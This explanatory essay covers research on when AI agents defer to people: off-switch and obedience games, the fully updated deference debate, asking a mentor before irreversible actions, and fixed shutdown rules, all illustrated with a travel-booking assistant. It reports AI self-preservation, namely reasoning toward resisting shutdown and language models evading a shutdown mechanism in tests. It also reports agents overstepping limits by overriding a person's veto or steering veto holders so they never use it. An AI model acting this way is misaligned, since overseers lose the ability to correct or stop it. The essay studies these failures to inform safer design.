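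| Assistant's belief | True w | Utility if it books alone | Utility if it proposes the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every w equally likely | Drawn from that range | 5.50 | 6.10 |
| Certain that w is 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.00 | 7.72 |
| Certain that w is 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 4.88 |

The assistant can't tell the last two cases apart, so it books the flight on its own in both. If it is wrong, the traveller loses 2.88 by not having a veto, about ten times what they would lose by having one if the assistant is right. The veto is therefore worth keeping if the chance of such a mistake is above about 9%. But an assistant with a faulty model may also miscalculate that chance.

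Designers can't get an agent to leave the right decisions to people just by making it more uncertain about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that serves many customers and gets a noisy indication of what each one wants. The robot was most useful on average when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait for approval but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

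### When obedience loses value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives orders instead of judging proposals. In each round, the person orders an action, usually but not always the best one for them. The robot can obey, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate the person's weights and choose the action itself.

A robot with a correct model does at least as well on average by choosing for itself as by obeying, and better if the person sometimes errs. It can learn from past orders what the person generally wants, and use that to correct a mistaken one. In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The eventual gain was larger for erratic people, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

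The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

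The travel example shows how a missing feature leads to disobedience. No weight w on speed versus comfort makes the car the best option, so an assistant that assumes linear utility over those two features would never obey an order to book it. It would treat the order as a mistake even if the traveller gave it ten times in a row. But the traveller might be judging each trip by the worse of its two scores, or might need the car at the destination, which the assistant's model leaves out.

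Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem, which works as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation.
2. For each order, it finds the weights that fit that order best and checks whether they would make the order the right choice.
3. If this fails more than occasionally, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

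This robot did better than one that trusted its model from the start when the model was missing features, and equally well when the model was complete. The test can only detect omissions that produce orders the model can't explain. If a traveller always orders the sleeper because it has low emissions, the assistant can attribute that to a love of comfort, and the omission goes undetected until a comfortable but polluting option appears.

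The test uses the best-fitting weights because doing so gives the person the benefit of the doubt. A robot that uses them follows the first order whenever some set of weights would justify it. A Bayesian robot may disobey that order if its prior makes those weights unlikely enough. This is compatible with Benavoli and colleagues' advice to avoid single estimates, because the two games differ. When the person has already given an order, a single estimate can fit it closely. In the game Benavoli and colleagues study, the person can intervene only if the agent waits, and an agent with a single estimate has no reason to wait.

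### Fully updated deference

The strongest version of the objection concerns agents that can keep learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

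Uncertainty about what people want can give an AI a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose an AI thinks that people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer runs to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. If it picks one or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, which may well achieve more than half by the AI's own measure.

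However, the AI can also avoid the switch, find out which of the two theories is right, and then act on the answer. By its own measure, this is its best option. If the AI can foresee that it will eventually learn enough, it already has a reason to resist.

The same thing can happen in the travel example. If the assistant proposes the flight and respects a veto, expected utility is 6.35. If it treats the veto as evidence that w is below 0.52 and books the sleeper anyway, expected utility rises to 7.00. If it keeps asking until it knows w exactly, expected utility can reach 7.03. According to the assistant's model, then, overriding the veto benefits the traveller. But a traveller who judges each trip by its worse score would have rejected the flight because they wanted the car. They value the car at 5.2 and the sleeper at 2, and the assistant could not discover its mistake by learning more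 about w.

One of Russell's replies was that an agent shouldn't become certain of something false if it starts with a broad prior and updates it properly. That could happen only if the prior gave the truth a probability of zero, as in the paperclip example. While it is still uncertain, the agent will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone can currently write down, this average will be far from what people value.

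Russell also argued that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action. By the logic of the off-switch game, the agent would propose that action and let the person decide, unless it already knew what the person would decide, in which case it would be indifferent between proposing it and doing it.

Indifference does little to protect the person, though. Benavoli and colleagues show that if communication has any downside, an agent that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. For example, a fare might rise while the assistant waits for an answer.

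Russell pointed out that a model can be slightly wrong without doing much harm. If an AI's final estimate still gives people 99.9% of the best achievable utility, that is probably far better than they could do themselves. This is a fair point about small errors in known weights, which do little harm when the options are limited. It is much less reassuring about omitted objectives, because an agent that optimizes hard enough can drive those to their lowest possible values.

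According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. If it couldn't, Russell's replies succeed. Simulations by Milli and colleagues suggest that it could, at least in simple cases, because robots whose models were missing features kept disobeying when they should have obeyed. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that people have no reason to shut down, rather than one that accepts shutdown, and that people would have to be sure of the rule before they switched the AI on.

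### Asking for help before irreversible mistakes

Another approach is for the agent to ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar, even if it is confident about what the person wants. This matters most when a mistake is permanent, because the agent can't learn by trial and error. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without outside information, the agent can't tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt.

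*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's score in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities. Regret is the mentor's overall score minus the agent's.

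Small risks add up quickly under this measure. With a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each of 5,000 rounds, the chance of avoiding one throughout is less than 1%.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, without limits on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one, so it has to guess in most of them.

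They then assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and that advice carries over between similar situations. The second assumption means that if the mentor recommends an action in situation s′, taking it in a nearby situation s raises the risk by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a constant.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a general version of the method:

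1. An ordinary learning algorithm suggests an action, based on what the mentor has done before.
2. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it follows the suggestion.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

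Each mistake then adds at most L × ε to the risk, because the agent only acts alone in familiar situations. If the learning algorithm makes R mistakes, the total added risk is at most L × ε × R. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but makes the agent ask more questions. With n features describing each situation, halving ε can multiply the number of unfamiliar situations by 2ⁿ.

With suitable settings, the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The 2025 paper extends this to Markov decision processes (MDPs) with irreversible actions, unlimited states and no resets. It proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the agent asks less and less often.

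This result matters because the agent has to be useful as well as safe, but the share of steps on which it asks can fall extremely slowly. Over T steps, that share shrinks like 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. Ignoring constants, an agent with two features would ask on 10% of the first million steps. With ten features it would ask on about 53%, and getting down to 10% would take 10²² steps.

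The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is and how well the agent judges which situations are similar. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would have to treat them as different. Plaut and colleagues say that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

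For a travel assistant, this approach means asking before the first non-refundable booking of an unfamiliar kind, even if the assistant is almost certain what the traveller would choose. This helps with false confidence, but only if the assistant can recognize that a situation is new.

### Deference as a fixed rule

Designers can also require an agent to defer to the person whatever the agent believes. For example, a rule could make a travel assistant stop whenever the traveller tells it to, even if the assistant is certain that carrying on would be better for the traveller.

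A rule like this is hard to express as one more objective with a large weight. In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues try adding a bonus γ to the agent's utility when it follows the person's instruction about whether to shut down. The agent will always comply only if γ is larger than anything it could gain on its task by disobeying. With trips scored from 0 to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one booking. But if an assistant is handling 20 bookings and could gain one point on each by ignoring a shutdown instruction, the 20 points outweigh the bonus and it will ignore the instruction.

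No finite bonus for complying works for every number of tasks, so Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction strict priority. The agent first checks which options comply, then considers the task only to choose among those. They recommend building this priority in because an agent may not learn it from examples of people's preferences. For instance, if the examples leave out whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent learns whichever answer was more common.

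Writing the rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though system prompts are supposed to take precedence.

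An agent can also weaken a veto without breaking the rule. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with settled goals has a reason to influence the people who hold the veto so that they never use it. Benavoli and colleagues use an existing definition of the shutdown problem, under which an agent must not try to prevent or cause a shutdown. A travel assistant could meet this requirement and still describe every flight so attractively that nobody rejects any of them.

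Deference that follows from uncertainty protects people when the agent is unsure of their preferences. It also adjusts to the person, so a car can ignore a toddler's instructions and follow an adult's. It fails when the agent is wrongly confident. A fixed rule to defer still works in that case, because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of w or of its own reliability. In the travel example, the rule leaves the traveller 2.88 better off when the assistant is certain and wrong, and 0.28 worse off when it is certain and right.

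An agent with a fixed rule to obey will carry out mistaken orders and orders from people who shouldn't be giving them. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control. A designer can limit who may give which instructions, but the agent then has to recognize who is speaking.

A rule about accepting shutdown also doesn't cover when the agent should ask. An assistant could obey every instruction to stop and still buy a non-refundable flight before the traveller has seen it. Designers can use the fixed rule for stopping, and have the agent decide when to ask first based on how uncertain it is and how unfamiliar the situation is. A second fixed rule could require approval for every purchase the traveller can't undo, since switching the agent off won't get the money back.
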